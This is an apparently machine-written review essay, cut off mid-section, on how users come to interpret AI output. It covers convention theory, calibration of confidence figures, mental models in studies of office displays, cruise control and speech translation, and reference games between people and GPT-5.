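# How users settle on readings of AI output, and whether misreadings persist

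## What a conventional reading of AI output is, and when it is a misreading

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary prose. People who use them regularly stop puzzling over each reply and come to interpret certain features of it in a fixed way. A reading is what a user takes an output to show about the answer, the system, or how the system will behave next. Some readings are misreadings, and some of those persist despite long use and plenty of evidence against them.

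Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on a public holiday, and the reply is "I'm 90% sure it does." One person takes the figure to mean that about nine in ten answers marked this way will be right. Another takes the reply as a polite yes. A third assumes that the system checked how far its sources agree. Someone else treats it as a colleague's word, and would blame the system if the museum turned out to be closed. A cautious user may take it as advice to check the museum's website. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) observes that non-specialist users take chatbot sentences in their ordinary meanings, but ordinary English allows all of these readings.

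### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of how people settle on one way of doing things, including how they signal, in his book *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, in which people benefit from matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they do not.

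Signalling poses the same kind of problem. In Lewis's example a church sexton can see whether the British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. He hangs no lantern, one or two, and Paul Revere, watching the belfry, goes home, warns people of an attack by land, or warns them of an attack by sea. With three situations and three signals there are six codes that give each situation its own signal, and any of the six would do. On the 1969 definition the code is a convention if the following conditions hold, and if it is common knowledge that they hold (both men know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on):

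1. Everyone conforms. The sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere acts accordingly.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way. Both men want the right warning to go out.
4. Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all the others, or all but one, conform. Given that Revere takes one lantern to mean "land", the sexton wants to hang one for land.
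5. Some incompatible alternative would have served. Had they started with two lanterns for land and one for sea, both would now prefer to keep to that.

Expectation and preference together keep the code going. If the sexton switched signals on his own, he would send Revere to the wrong people, so neither man gains by deviating alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) treats arbitrariness and stability as the two ideas central to accounts of convention since Lewis, and the lantern code is both arbitrary and stable.

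Lewis's 1969 definition covers only actions, but a reading is a belief. In his 1975 revision, the expectation that others will conform must give each person a good reason to conform, and that reason can be evidence for a belief as well as a motive for an act. This let him describe a language as a convention of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to avoid sentences that are untrue in the language and hearers believe what they hear. Someone who takes a chatbot's "90% sure" at face value is showing this kind of trust. Such readings are hard to judge, in large part because it is unclear whether anything about the chatbot corresponds to a speaker's truthfulness.

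### Common ground

Common ground is what partners in a conversation take themselves to share and build on. Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about the visit, but neither can assume that the other knows. If she had emailed them together, the visit would have become common ground.

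The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from joint experience, from communal common ground, which people presume once they recognise each other as members of the same group, such as dentists or English speakers. People extend both kinds through grounding, in which the listener says "uh-huh" or asks "What?" and the speaker goes on or repairs the sentence, until both accept that the point is understood well enough for their purpose.

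Two weather forecasters who have compared notes for years may well have common ground about what "90%" means. A chatbot's user has much less to go on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that chatbots have no hometown, degree or profession from which a partner could infer what they take for granted. It suggests that people manage by pretending the chatbot is a real agent of a nonstandard type. Products that store notes on earlier conversations now give users something closer to a shared history. Even so, a smooth exchange is weak evidence of a shared meaning, because a user who never asks what the figure means will rarely be told that they have misread it.

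### Habit, shared habit and convention

A "conventional" reading can be one user's habit, a habit that many users formed independently, or a reading that people keep to because others do.

A chatbot user might have a private rule of pasting in any answer marked 90% or higher and checking the rest. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that such private regularities can be conventions in Lewis's sense, between a person's earlier and later selves. Kate, for example, wakes at night, takes a pill and forgets whether she has taken it, so she starts tipping the medicine bottle over afterwards. The overturned bottle is a signal from earlier Kate to later Kate, and the opposite code would have worked as well. Such conventions tend to be less stable than group ones because only one person has to change, but some are very stable because relearning takes a lot of effort, as when a programmer sticks with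 the first language they learned. The chatbot user's case is only partly similar, because Kate both sends and reads her signal, while the user only reads the percentages and can't make the marked answers right by deciding to rely on them.

Thousands of people may follow the same rule without any of them doing so because others do. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls such a pattern a custom. For example, people put up umbrellas when it rains. They know that everyone else does too, but that isn't why they do it. If most newcomers read "90% sure" from a chatbot as they would from a careful friend, their readings match because they all learned to talk with human beings.

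In a convention in the strict sense, each person's conformity depends on other people's. Bicchieri's examples include traffic lights and language. An office could develop a convention around AI output in which analysts forward only summaries labelled "high confidence" and managers treat whatever they receive as ready to use. An analyst who privately decides that the label is worthless still has a reason to go along, because the managers will still expect labelled summaries. Researchers have also looked for conventions between a person and a model, in games where people and GPT-5 name abstract figures together.

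A convention and a shared habit can look identical from the outside. To tell them apart, one has to ask what people would do if the others stopped. The answer also affects how long a mistaken reading can last. A convention sustains itself, and ending it requires most participants to change their expectations at about the same time. But any user who finds that a shared habit fails can drop it alone, immediately, and lose nothing. If a false shared habit lasts anyway, something else must explain it, perhaps a bias the users have in common or feedback that never reaches them.

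Some of Lewis's critics would soften this contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tyler Burge, who argues that inertia, superstition and ignorance help to stabilise conventions alongside self-interest. It also cites Ruth Millikan, who defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent. By Millikan's definition, a user who copies a colleague's way of reading confidence figures without thinking about it is already following a convention. Whichever definition is used, the practical question is still whether a user who saw the error could act on it alone.

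### When a reading is wrong

A conventional reading of AI output can be mistaken because it involves claims that could be false. A pure convention, such as driving on the left in England, involves no such claims. Whether a chatbot marks high confidence with "very likely" or "90%" is arbitrary, but a user who takes either to mean that the marked answers are right nine times in ten is mistaken if they aren't. A reading can be wrong as a prediction of behaviour, as a description of the process behind the output, or as a belief about who has committed to what.

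Prediction is the easiest of these to state exactly. For confidence figures the test is calibration, the match between stated or perceived confidence and the actual rate of being right. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every figure *p*,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

If the 90% mark is accurate, about 180 out of 200 answers that carry it should be correct. A single wrong answer doesn't show that the mark is inaccurate, and a short run of correct answers is only weak evidence that it is accurate. If answers are independent, a user's first five will all be correct 59% of the time when the true rate is 90%, and still 24% of the time when it is 75%.

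People can predict a system's behavior well without knowing how it works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can master without understanding the thermodynamic cycle that cools it.

A reading can also misdescribe the process that produces the output. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes this process. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, the program adds it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's numerical weights so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. They then train it further on sample answers and on human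 preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This later training changes the same weights and steers the model towards wording that raters judge more helpful, harmless or honest.

A model produces the phrase "90% sure" the same way it produces any other phrase, as a probable continuation given the question, the text it learned from and the answers that raters preferred. It doesn't have to count its sources to produce the figure, though the figure could still track accuracy. A product may also search the web before it answers, so a correct description has to cover the product as well as the model inside it.

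A reading can also fail by crediting the output with a commitment that nobody made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground treats a commitment as a relation between one party, another party who can hold them to it, and what the first has undertaken. The second party must also accept it. If Fred tells Wilma that he will mow the lawn and she laughs it off as a joke, she cannot hold him to it later. *Empty Commitments* (2026) takes an older idea from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot perform the act, and applies it to AI agents. If a chatbot outputs "I'll remind you on Friday" but has no means of sending reminders, the user may accept in good faith, but there is nobody to keep the promise.

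Plain statements raise the same difficulty. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that to assert something is to present oneself as in a position to know it, and that models trained on human ratings assert things without access to any justification, as when a model states the time of a meeting without access to a calendar. Others doubt that chatbots assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out the argument that assertion requires intentions, which models may lack, along with the reply that "quasi-assertion" might pass on knowledge equally well, much as an airport announcement seems to inform passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. The example also suggests that the airport is committed to the announcement, since passengers may reasonably hold it to what they hear. For a chatbot, the committed party would be the company that runs it,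 if the company has committed to anything. We can judge a user's reading without settling this dispute, because a sentence can keep its ordinary meaning whether or not the chatbot performs a speech act. A user can therefore be right about what "90% sure" means but wrong to think that anyone vouches for it.

If the museum chatbot's figures are well calibrated, a user who believes that "90%" means nine sources in ten agreed will predict the error rate well but misunderstand the process behind the figure. Conversely, the slogan "just autocomplete", which Lin discusses, starts from a true fact about training, but someone who treats it as a complete account of current systems will expect them to fail at tasks they do well. Ordinary use can expose a bad prediction, but a false belief about the process may cause no problems as long as the predictions hold, and a mistaken belief that the output made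 a commitment goes unnoticed until someone tries to enforce it.

### Mental models, folk theories and reliance

A reading usually rests on a mental model, which is a user's working picture of how a system behaves and why. Popowski and colleagues hold that a mental model must let the user work out what-ifs, such as how the answer would change if the question did. A folk theory is a looser, informal and often incomplete explanation of how a technology works. It is often shared among users and may include the motives of the company that built the technology. Lin stresses that "folk" describes the explanation, not the person, so researchers hold folk theories too.

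These mental models influence how users read an output. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. Users with a computing background or long experience treated such a reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting autonomously and found the reply uncanny. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), users' mental models of these systems are often technically inaccurate, and they accommodate contradictions that would otherwise make users reconsider the tool's reliability.

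A count of wrong acceptances is a poor measure of misreading, because users can accept a wrong answer without having misread the AI's stated confidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, the observable behaviour of taking or rejecting advice. Over-reliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right from wrong advice case by case, which a correct reading of the confidence figure does not guarantee. Someone who accepts a hundred answers marked 90% from a perfectly calibrated chatbot can expect about ninety right answers and ten instances of over-reliance, even if they understand the figure correctly. Someone who rejects all hundred avoids the ten errors but also rejects about ninety right answers, which is under-reliance.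 A user may know exactly what "90%" means and decide that checking every museum's opening hours is more trouble than occasionally finding one closed.

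## What users learn about a system from weeks of use

Repeated use gives people a chance to correct a misreading, because each output they can check tests what they believe about the system. Researchers have studied which beliefs change, both over weeks of use and in shorter experiments. The results suggest that people correct specific beliefs, such as what information a system uses, more readily than their general picture of how it works.

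### A display on the manager's door

Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied this question in *How it Works*, at a time when spam filters and product recommenders were the familiar examples of intelligent software. In a university's human resources department, they installed a system that estimated whether each of four managers could be interrupted. Over six weeks they interviewed eight office workers who reported to those managers. None of the workers knew anything about programming or machine learning.

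For three months before the study, a program prompted each manager once an hour to report how interruptible they were. It also logged keyboard and mouse activity, events in the windows on the screen, nearby wireless access points and sound. The researchers' software then looked for features of these logs that correlated with each manager's answers, and built a separate statistical model for each manager. In cross-validation, which tests a model on answers left out of its training, the models matched between 93.8% and 98.2% of the managers' own reports. A screen outside each office showed the current estimate as a colour, from red for "do not interrupt" to green, with yellow when the estimate was between the two. The researchers froze the models after training, so the system stayed the same while the workers learned about it.

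The colours came from an older signal. Some years earlier, staff had put ceramic tags on the doors, green on one side and red on the other. By the time of the study, only a few people still turned the tags, though several employees believed that all their colleagues did.

The workers judged for themselves whether a manager was free by looking at the door, listening for talking and sometimes checking the manager's online calendar. The system could not detect the door, calendar appointments or whether the manager was in the room, so it sometimes marked a manager who had left as interruptible. Half of the workers saw only the colour, while the other half also saw up to three of the features that contributed most to the current estimate, in phrases such as "talking detected".

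The researchers interviewed each worker once before the installation and four times after it, about a week apart. They asked what the computer could sense, which inputs mattered most and how it turned them into a colour. Over the weeks, the workers named fewer sensors but about as many correct ones (an average of 2.1 at the start and 2.0 at the end), so a larger share of the sensors they named was correct. Their reasons were not always good. One worker ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", which happened to be correct. Another ruled out sound because the display had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office, but all four models relied on whether someone was talking. Seeing the features on the screen made no significant difference. Workers who learned of an unfamiliar input there, such as which window was in use, had nearly always stopped mentioning it by the next interview.

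The workers' overall accounts of the system hardly changed. Two thought it applied fixed yes-or-no rules, such as whether the manager was on the phone or whether there were voices in the room. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked the activity up in a list ordered by importance. Three thought it compared current activity with the manager's past behaviour, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed the manager set the colour by hand. Workers adjusted their accounts by adding and removing inputs, or by adding a rule for a special case. One added a "confused" state to explain why the display kept changing colour.

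The eighth worker doubted that a computer could judge interruptibility. When the interviewer asked why the display might be red while the manager was free, the worker suggested that the manager had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". This worker was in the group that saw the features, and took them as the manager's justification for the colour she had chosen. Nothing on the display could have shown this belief to be wrong, because the worker could explain any mismatch by assuming the manager had forgotten to change the colour. Asking the manager would have settled the matter, but the workers rarely discussed the system even with each other, and some worried that doing so would be "cheating".

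Tullio and colleagues considered whether this was "cognitive lockup", Moray's term for the way experienced operators fit a fault into their existing picture of a machine instead of rethinking it. They doubted it, since the workers had only five weeks' experience and several had little confidence in their own accounts. They suspected instead that the feedback was too detailed. Someone who reads that keyboard activity affects the estimate still doesn't know how the program learned what keyboard activity means. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) supports this explanation, since participants given structural knowledge of a music recommender quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning.

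Eight people in one department are too few to show how common any of these accounts is. The workers also had little reason to study the display closely, since people reported relying on it to decide whether to interrupt in only nine of the 43 short surveys they filled in at the office doors. Tullio and colleagues treat the stability of the accounts as a sign that their interviews were reliable, but asking people to explain the same system every week may encourage them to repeat what they said before.

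### Early successes and early errors

If users' first impressions of a system last, it matters whether they see it succeed or fail first. Two experiments tested the effect of this order in sessions with about 20 minutes of use, so they show how impressions form but not whether those impressions last for weeks.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports a study in which 116 people reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each photograph came with a name, supposedly from an image classifier, and a highlighted region that explained the choice. An entomologist on the team had prepared the names and highlights, with 19 names right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Some had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, while the rest knew little or nothing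 about it. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

Experienced participants who saw the errors first had lower average trust than any other group. Experienced participants who saw the correct names first changed their trust the most, adjusting it as they encountered errors. Novices relied on the system too much, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to their inability to recognise its mistakes.

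The gap in average trust is weaker evidence of a lasting first impression than it seems, because there would be a large gap even if trust exactly matched the share of correct names so far. Over the eight ratings, that share would average about 80% with the correct names first and about 17% with the errors first, although both sequences end at 47.5%. The changes in trust are better evidence. If trust matched the share of correct names, it would fall by 52.5 points in the first order and rise by 47.5 in the second, which are similar amounts. But experienced participants who started with errors changed their trust significantly less than those who started with successes.

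The second experiment measured what people understood as well as how they acted. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) gave students a program that searched 30 cooking videos for activities such as cutting a carrot. The students had to decide whether kitchen staff were following certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the program detected well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. Of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 saw the program's strengths first and the other 53 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind an answer, the activities the program had detected in them and its confidence in each component.

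Students who saw the program's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated its accuracy at the things it detected well and were less sure of their estimates. Those who saw the strengths first judged these strengths more accurately but made more mistakes, apparently because they relied on the program too much. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in task errors and in estimates of the strengths. Still, the result confirms that users can become more careful about relying on a program while having a less accurate picture of what it can do, as happened with the students who saw its errors early.

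The order did not measurably affect how well students judged the program's weaknesses. Nourani and colleagues suspect that some weaknesses were too hard to find. The program sorted videos into matches and non-matches, usually with more non-matches, so a student would have had to watch many videos to find an activity the program had missed.

The explanations increased students' confidence without improving their understanding. At the end, each student predicted whether the program would report a match for each of 12 still pictures. Students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations (guessing would give 50%), but those who had seen explanations were more confident. Those students had needed fewer searches per rule to reach the same accuracy on the task. The explanations may have saved students effort, and probably also gave them the impression that they understood the program.

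### Warnings that drivers never saw confirmed

Users often form a picture of a system from someone's description before they see any output. In a simulated trainer for job interviews, Chu and colleagues (2025) found that people agreed more with an AI model's outputs when the model was described as advanced than when it was described as basic. Research on adaptive cruise control shows what happens to such beliefs with use. This system keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to intervene.

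Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published a simulator experiment in 2013, also reported in Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with an identical system. Seventeen had read a correct description of the system, 17 an idealised one that left out its problems, and 17 one that warned of problems that never occurred.

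With experience, the drivers' beliefs converged on those of the correctly informed group. Drivers who had read the idealised account discovered the missing problems by running into them, and drivers who had read the false warnings tended to stop believing them. Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group and, from a lower start, in the falsely warned group, but it kept falling among drivers who had read the idealised account and did not recover. These drivers met the same problems as the correctly informed group, so their loss of trust seems to have come from surprise rather than from the failures themselves.

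The drivers also had a visual side task, and how often they completed it served as a measure of alertness. Correctly informed drivers completed it less often when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers who knew of no limitations did so only after a first failure. By the second drive, those given false warnings were already less alert to the supposed problems.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on a real road ten times over two months. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive (185 km, or three and a half hours). Limitations that the drivers did not experience tended to disappear from their mental models, even though the manual's warnings were true. People appear to gradually drop warnings that nothing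 confirms, which made drivers' beliefs more accurate in the simulator, where the warnings were false, but less accurate on the road.

Beggiato and colleagues therefore recommend periodically reminding drivers what the system can't do. A failure can also remind them. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* that users' mental models became more accurate after they experienced a failure. But learning this way is dangerous in a car, and users of any reliable system may go a long time before a failure corrects their mental models.

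### Which translation errors people learn to notice

Users learn from a system's failure only if they recognise it. Failures in machine translation are hard to recognise, since many people use it because they can't read or follow the original. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied 45 people with different levels of French. Each worked through 16 short passages of spoken French that Whisper, a widely used speech model, had translated into English sentence by sentence.

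For every passage, participants decided which sentences to accept and which to replace with a professional translation. A separate program then used the resulting text to answer a multiple-choice question. If it answered correctly, the participant earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each replacement. In a four-sentence passage, each replacement took off 3 points, so replacing all four left none. If the program answered wrongly, the participant lost 6 points. The best strategy was to replace only the sentence with an error that would lead to a wrong answer, and to replace nothing if there was no such error. Eleven of the 16 passages contained such errors.

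Han and colleagues measured learning by how far each participant's score fell short of the best possible score. The shortfall shrank with practice for people with fluent or intermediate French. Intermediate speakers improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the beginning. The shortfall grew for people with only basic French because they replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty. They became more cautious with experience but did not learn where the errors were.

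Participants learned most readily to notice incomplete or unnatural English, and errors caused by noisy audio or similar-sounding words. They were already fairly good with rare words and names. They had the most difficulty with errors related to the topic. Whisper translated passages about sports less well than passages about science, but participants made little use of this, even though they knew every passage would be about one or the other. Han and colleagues suggest that people didn't recognise the topic when nothing on the screen pointed it out. It may also matter that people can notice a clumsy sentence on its own, but must compare results across several passages to notice a difference between topics.

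The study also tested two kinds of help, with 15 people in each condition. Some saw the speech model's transcription of the French, and others saw the English with likely errors highlighted.

| Help shown | Average final score | Questions answered correctly | Score, intermediate French | Score, fluent French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.87 | 64.58% | 30.00 | 71.00 |
| Transcription | 49.80 | 67.99% | 56.67 | 54.20 |
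| Highlighted errors | 38.53 | 70.00% | 34.14 | 43.00 |

Transcriptions helped intermediate speakers most, probably because they could see where the model had misheard a word. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcriptions, and may have read the text instead of listening closely. With only five fluent speakers in each of those two conditions, that drop could easily be due to chance. Highlighting produced the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because people often replaced whatever was highlighted and had little reason to work out for themselves when the translation was likely to fail. The highlighting also used a correct transcription, which an ordinary translation app would not have.

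### Correcting a detail and revising the picture

Across these studies, people tended to correct a belief when a recognisable event contradicted it and they could change it without rethinking anything else. A driver whose cruise control fails in an unexpected situation can add that situation to a list of limitations, and a worker can cross cameras off a list of sensors. People's overall picture of how a system works is harder to correct because they use it to explain the events that might count against it. To replace it, they need another account of how the system gets from its inputs to its output, and the output alone seldom provides one. Practice can therefore make a user's detailed beliefs more accurate without improving the overall picture.

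The evidence for this contrast is thin. Of these studies, only Tullio and colleagues' followed both kinds of belief in the same people over several weeks, and it had eight participants. The driving research was mainly about what people thought the system could and couldn't do, and Han and colleagues inferred beliefs from people's choices about which sentences to replace. Not everyone needs a correct overall picture either, since a worker who thinks the system follows fixed rules may still predict the colour on the door well enough.

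Chatbots do many jobs, and companies replace the models behind them, whereas the office display and the cruise control each did one job and stayed the same while people learned about them. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined 139,535 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Within a few sessions, users settled into a small set of ways to phrase their requests, and they began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Habits seem to form quickly with chatbots too, though the logs record how people worded their requests, not what they believed about the replies.

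People's opinions of a chatbot can also improve with use without becoming more accurate. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, but these ratings don't measure whether they got better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people tend to talk to chatbots with mental models similar to those they use for other people. It calls for studies of whether they revise their beliefs about a chatbot over time as they would about a human partner.

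## People and GPT-5 naming abstract figures together

Unlike an office display or a cruise control, a chatbot can adapt to the person who is learning to interpret it, because each reply takes the earlier conversation as input. In principle, a person and a chatbot could therefore settle on a shared code, as two people do when they keep talking about the same things. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people do this by having them play repeated reference games, in which one player describes the same few pictures to another many times. Researchers now also run these games with a language model in place of one or both players.

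### How human pairs arrive at a name

The pictures are often tangrams, abstract figures built from triangles and other simple shapes. They have no established names, so the players have to invent some. In the version that Hawkins and colleagues analysed, with 83 pairs of people, each round went as follows:

1. Both players see the same 12 tangrams in a grid, which the program shuffles every round.
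2. The program highlights one tangram, the target, for one of the players, the director.
3. The director types a description. The other player, the matcher, can ask questions.
4. The matcher clicks on a tangram.
5. The director sees which tangram the matcher clicked, and the matcher sees the target.

Each tangram was the target once in every block of 12 rounds. With six blocks, the director had to describe each one six times.

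The descriptions quickly get shorter. A director might begin with "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" and end with "choir singer". The long version lets the matcher recognise the figure by either the raised arms or the resemblance to a singer. Once the matcher has clicked the right figure, the director has some evidence that the description worked and can risk dropping part of it. Hawkins and colleagues found that directors shortened a description more after a correct choice than after a wrong one, and that this depended on what had happened with that particular figure. Directors tended to drop whole phrases, and the words most likely to survive were those they had used for only one figure. The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first block to 4% in the last. According to *TRACE* (2026), human pairs in these games improved from 78% correct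 to 96%.

Different pairs chose different names for the same figure, such as "ghost" and "angel", and each pair kept using its own. The names are therefore arbitrary and stable, as Lewis's account of convention requires. Many psychologists call such a name a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement between two partners, and reserve "convention" for a whole community's usage. Lewis's definition covers both, since it allows a convention between just two people.

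The partners may also come to see the figures in a similar way. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), 151 pairs played a game in which five tangrams were targets in every block and five were targets only once. Messages shortened mainly for the repeated figures, so general practice or tiredness can't explain the shortening. Before and after the game, each player also described 20 other tangrams alone. Partners' descriptions of these 20 became slightly more alike, although they had never discussed them.

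### GPT-5 as a partner

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of a person and OpenAI's GPT-5, and pairs of GPT-5 copies. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, each the target five times, and the players took turns as director. After every round, both players saw the target and the matcher's choice. The researchers recruited 168 students for the first experiment and kept the data of the 109 who finished. They did not tell the students whether their partner was a person, and they made those with an AI partner wait for a random time, as if the program were looking for another player.

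The researchers measured accuracy, the number of words in each description, and how far a description shared its words with the pair's previous description of the same figure. For this overlap they used the Jaccard similarity. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two descriptions, it is

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical sets of words and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

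| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice the human figure by the last block |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 in the last block | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The mixed pairs improved at about the same rate as the human pairs, but they started so much lower that after four chances to learn each figure they still got about three in ten wrong. The AI pairs started at nearly the same level as the mixed pairs, so GPT-5's first descriptions were apparently no clearer to another copy of GPT-5 than to a person. One block of feedback then raised the AI pairs' accuracy from 56% to 86%, a level the mixed pairs never reached.

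Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure, falls when a pair shortens its description, even if the pair keeps the same name for the figure. A pair that cuts "leaping dancer with raised arm" to "leaping dancer" scores 2/5, while a pair that repeats a 58-word description unchanged scores 1. The AI pairs therefore scored higher than the human pairs partly because they did not shorten their descriptions. Shortening does less to explain the mixed pairs' low score, since they shortened less than the human pairs did.

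In the second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the most obvious differences between GPT-5 and a human player. They wrote a "Humanlike" prompt that told the model to compare the figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. They refined the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled people's. For example, a description might start as "leaping dancer" with a list of body parts and end as just "leaping dancer". Then 142 people played: 64 with another person, 39 with GPT-5 under the original prompt and 39 with GPT-5 under the new one.

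The new prompt shortened mixed pairs' messages to the human level. It also made these pairs slightly more accurate than those with the original prompt, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.04). Their accuracy and overlap remained well below those of human pairs. But two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt used short names and had very high accuracy and overlap. Jones and colleagues had not preregistered that comparison and had used such games to tune the prompt, so it shows only that GPT-5 can do this under favourable conditions.

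After the game, participants said whether they thought their partner was human. Only 12% thought GPT-5 was human with the original prompt, but 59% did with the new prompt, which is no different from guessing. With the new prompt, participants could see each mistake in the feedback over fifty rounds, and GPT-5 made more mistakes than a human partner would have, but they evidently did not take the mistakes as a sign that their partner was a model.

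### Why the mixed pairs fell behind

Among the explanations Jones and colleagues considered is that every word takes people time and effort, while a language model has no such reason to be brief. Players with an AI partner also wrote longer messages than players with a human one, so there may have been less pressure on either side to find a short name. But length was not the main cause, because in the second experiment mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs when their messages were equally short.

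A second possible cause of the gap in accuracy was the kind of description. In the first experiment, 68% of human pairs' descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater", and 12% were geometric. Among AI pairs, only 5% were pure analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% mixed the two. (GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, sorted the descriptions.) Geometric descriptions give little help to someone who sees the figure as a skater. But with the new prompt, 53% of AI pairs' descriptions were analogies and 12% were geometric, and the gap remained. These proportions still differed somewhat from those of human pairs, so style could explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain most of it.

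The third explanation concerned what directors did after a success. Directors kept more of a description's wording if it had worked the last time, except when GPT-5 directed a person, where success made no significant difference. A matcher who has just learned what a description refers to gains little if the director words it differently the next time. With the new prompt, though, more of the wording did carry over after a success, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

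The players may still have kept to their own names instead of taking up each other's. In the first experiment, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not use when its turn came to direct. Because the players alternated, a figure's next description often came from the other player, so overlap between descriptions would be low if each kept to their own wording. The second experiment did not remove this problem, since overlap stayed below the human level.

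Jones and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the players interpret the figures. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same training and instructions, so a name that suits one probably suits the other. Two people also interpret the figures in similar ways, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that their interpretations become more alike as they play. A person and GPT-5 may have too little in common for this to happen. This explanation fits the results, but its support comes mostly from ruling out other explanations, because neither experiment measured how GPT-5 interpreted the figures.

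Another experiment offers some indirect support. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave players an invented vocabulary of words such as "watopo" for coloured shapes, and let them change it as they played. Fifteen people played with Meta's Llama 3 70B. These pairs picked the right item about 66% of the time, compared with 80% for human pairs and 25% for guessing, and they improved over the rounds. Their final vocabulary was closer to the human pairs' than to the one that two copies of the model produced. Every item was a combination of shape, colour and number, which the model received as text. The players only had to agree on what to call an item, not on what it looked like, which may be why a person and a model could build a working vocabulary.

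The instruction to be brief may also have done some harm. Human directors shorten a name once they have evidence that the matcher understands it, but a prompt that asks for shorter names in later rounds applies even if the matcher doesn't understand. In a later paper on these games, Zeng, Jones and others point out that early shortening can hurt partners who don't see an object the same way.

### Whether two copies of a model form a convention

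The AI pairs' success was surprising because another team had just found the opposite. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. In each of four rounds, a director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher picked them out of a larger set and arranged them. The players could write as many messages as they liked but never swapped roles. The 89 pairs included every combination of people and GPT-5.2.

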